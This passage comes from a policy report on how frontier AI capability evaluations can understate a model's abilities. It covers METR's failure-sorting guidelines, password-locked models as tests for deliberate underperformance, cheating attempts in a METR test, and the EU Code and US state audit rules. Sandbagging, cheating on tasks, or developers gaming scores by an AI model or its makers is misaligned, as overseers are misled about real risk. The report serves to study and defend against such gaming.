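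Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test tasks. The evaluators find that 15 failures were refusals, 10 were crashes and 35 were real.

| Treatment of the 25 spurious failures | Score |
|---|---:|
| Leave them as failures | 40% |
| Fix the setup and rerun them (18 pass) | 58% |
| Count them as successes | 65% |

METR accepts either of the last two treatments. Counting all 25 as successes takes less work but probably overstates the model's skill. If the developer's threshold is 60%, a score of 58% falls just short, but adding a margin of 10 points would raise the estimate to 68%, and the developer would have to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

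A developer can game this method by labelling a refusal or a bug as a real failure. METR proposes that a third party read the transcripts and check the reason given for each failure. A developer could also dismiss successes as bugs or memorised answers. Under the guidelines, anyone who excludes a task needs specific evidence of memorisation, since a high score alone isn't enough. Evaluators who change and rerun a task because it seemed too easy need a clear bug or a new human baseline showing that the task has become easier.

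METR also treats it as evidence of gaming if the total score falls significantly after researchers exclude or repeat runs. At a product launch, the usual warning sign is a score that rises after exclusions.

The choice of scoring rule made a large difference in METR's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave by far the lowest of the three results. Using that rule for a safety decision could understate what the model can do.

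METR suggests, but doesn't require, that evaluators test the whole method on a password-locked model, which performs badly unless it receives a secret password. If they can't recover its full ability without the password, they might also miss a variant that a developer had deliberately weakened.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. METR recommends asking another team to try to raise it. A developer's product team often does similar work before a launch, so if its setup scores far higher on the same tasks, the evaluators' declaration was probably wrong.

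The guidelines are an unproven proposal. When METR published them, it had not used them in a full evaluation or tested whether the types of failure behave as it expected. In introducing them, METR labelled the wider collection version 0.1 and the accompanying protocol a "beta". METR's later sample safety framework (2025), based largely on the EU Code, also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins. It is an outline for companies to adapt, so the 2024 guidelines are still more useful for sorting failures one by one.

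### What outside testers need

Outside testers can repeat a developer's mistakes if the developer controls what they receive. To avoid this, they first need the final model, or a pre-release version whose saved answers they can later compare with the released model's.

Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Developers sometimes keep a "helpful-only" variant, which has not been trained to decline them. OpenAI switched off the classifiers outside the model for the UK institute's test of Astra, but this doesn't necessarily remove the refusals trained into the model itself. A tester's report should therefore state which safeguards were on and which were off.

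The EU Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That is a short time for a team that has to build tasks, tune a harness, run the tests and review the failures. Testers also need enough computing power to repeat runs, because a single attempt can miss much of what a model can do, as Epoch AI found with Astra on unsolved mathematics problems.

Transcripts let testers tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it, and whether it succeeded genuinely or cheated. Access to the model's reasoning also helps, although its written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached its answer. The developer shouldn't study the testers' prompts, because it could then prepare its next model for the same questions. The Code bars it from storing or analysing the testers' inputs and outputs without their express permission.

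Finally, testers need the freedom to publish. Because OpenAI could review and approve METR's post on Sol, outsiders have only METR's word that the review didn't affect its conclusions. A better contract would let the developer remove trade secrets and details that could help attackers, but not the score, the setup or a description of the access it gave testers.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code comes closest to banning under-elicitation. Companies can voluntarily sign it to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose obligations are binding. The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the rules it covers.

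For risk assessments, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) generally defines "model" to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A developer could not comply by testing one weak version and ignoring a stronger one.

Its rules on elicitation are just as relevant. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities, such as more computing, better tools, prompt engineering and further training. They have to meet two minimum standards:

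- The setup must match what the relevant attackers could get from the model.
- It must match the expected use of the model, including equivalent harnesses and tools in the products the developer plans.

In the invented example above, the developer would break the second rule by advertising the model with its coding agent but testing its hacking ability with only a basic command line. It would probably break the first rule by leaving refusals on during the test, if the relevant attackers could bypass them.

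The Code also requires testing teams to have both technical and subject expertise, and suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Teams must have enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. A company could meet these minimums and still keep its best people on the product. A developer that relies on safeguards must check that they work as planned and hold up under attack, so testing a stronger filter than the one in use would not be enough.

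Outside evaluation is normally required as well. A developer can go without only if it searches early and can't find qualified evaluators, or if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process.

The second exception gives developers a further reason to want low scores. One of its conditions is that the new model scores no higher than the older one on light benchmarks, apart from a negligible or harmless difference. Suppose the older model scores 60% and the new one would score 64% with a good setup. A weaker setup that lowered the new model's score to 59% would make it appear to meet the condition. The developer may then avoid the outside evaluation that could have exposed the weak setup, and it need not publish a summary of its report on the model.

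But a low benchmark score isn't enough. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenarios, know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk, and leave a wide enough margin for measurement error. A company that knowingly weakened the setup would struggle to meet those conditions honestly.

The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Code, developers must keep detailed records of their evaluations and give them to the EU's AI Office on request, so officials could make the launch comparison even when the published summary leaves out the settings. They would still need to ask for the records and have staff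 who can interpret them. When the Code came out, its lead drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Illinois, New York and California

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement of the three US states with laws on advanced models. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

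The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and reports. The law doesn't require the auditor to repeat any capability test, and it sets no standard for elicitation like the EU's. The developer defines its own thresholds and describes how it will assess them. If its framework allows testing at medium effort with one attempt, an auditor could find that the developer complied even though the launch used maximum effort and eight attempts.

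Secretly substituting a weaker model would be riskier for the developer. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer that knowingly tested a weaker variant but claimed to have tested the released model could break that rule if the difference was material. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

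Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The summaries must be machine-readable to help people verify claims. The law doesn't explicitly require them to include the full test settings, which would make them far more useful.

New York's RAISE Act and California's existing law on advanced models don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but later negotiations removed it. Neither law therefore guarantees that an outside auditor will see which variant or setup a developer used.

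California added two laws in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says it takes effect on 1 January and sets requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence. An organisation that reran the tests could catch a weak setup, but a developer that fears the result doesn't have to take part.

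The other law regulates the auditors. Under the version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who conducts a covered audit from 2029 must register with the state. Auditors can't review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who had a major role in the work under review at that company in the previous 12 months. These audits cover the internal controls, processes and systems needed to comply with California law, so the law doesn't create a general duty to test what models can do.

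One of its reporting rules could still help expose a weak safety test. An auditor must describe important gaps in the evidence or access it received, and anything within the scope of the audit that it didn't assess. If the audit included a company's capability testing and the auditor couldn't see the records for the final model, the report should disclose that. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's reporting standards instead, if the report covers the subjects the law requires.

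### Voluntary promises from September 2026

Developers have also made promises that could go further than these laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

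Embedded evaluators could catch choices that a published report doesn't show. With access to the full list of variants and runs, they could see if the safety team had tested the weakest of five candidates. They could also see which engineers worked on each test and whether the product team had already found a better setup. But evaluators who see only the records the safety team selects would learn little more than an outside reader.

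On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could catch a weak variant or setup only if its contract covers the capability tests and gives it access to both the launch and the safety records. A company that wants outsiders to trust a low score could publish those terms before the audit begins, along with the auditor's right to report any access it was refused.
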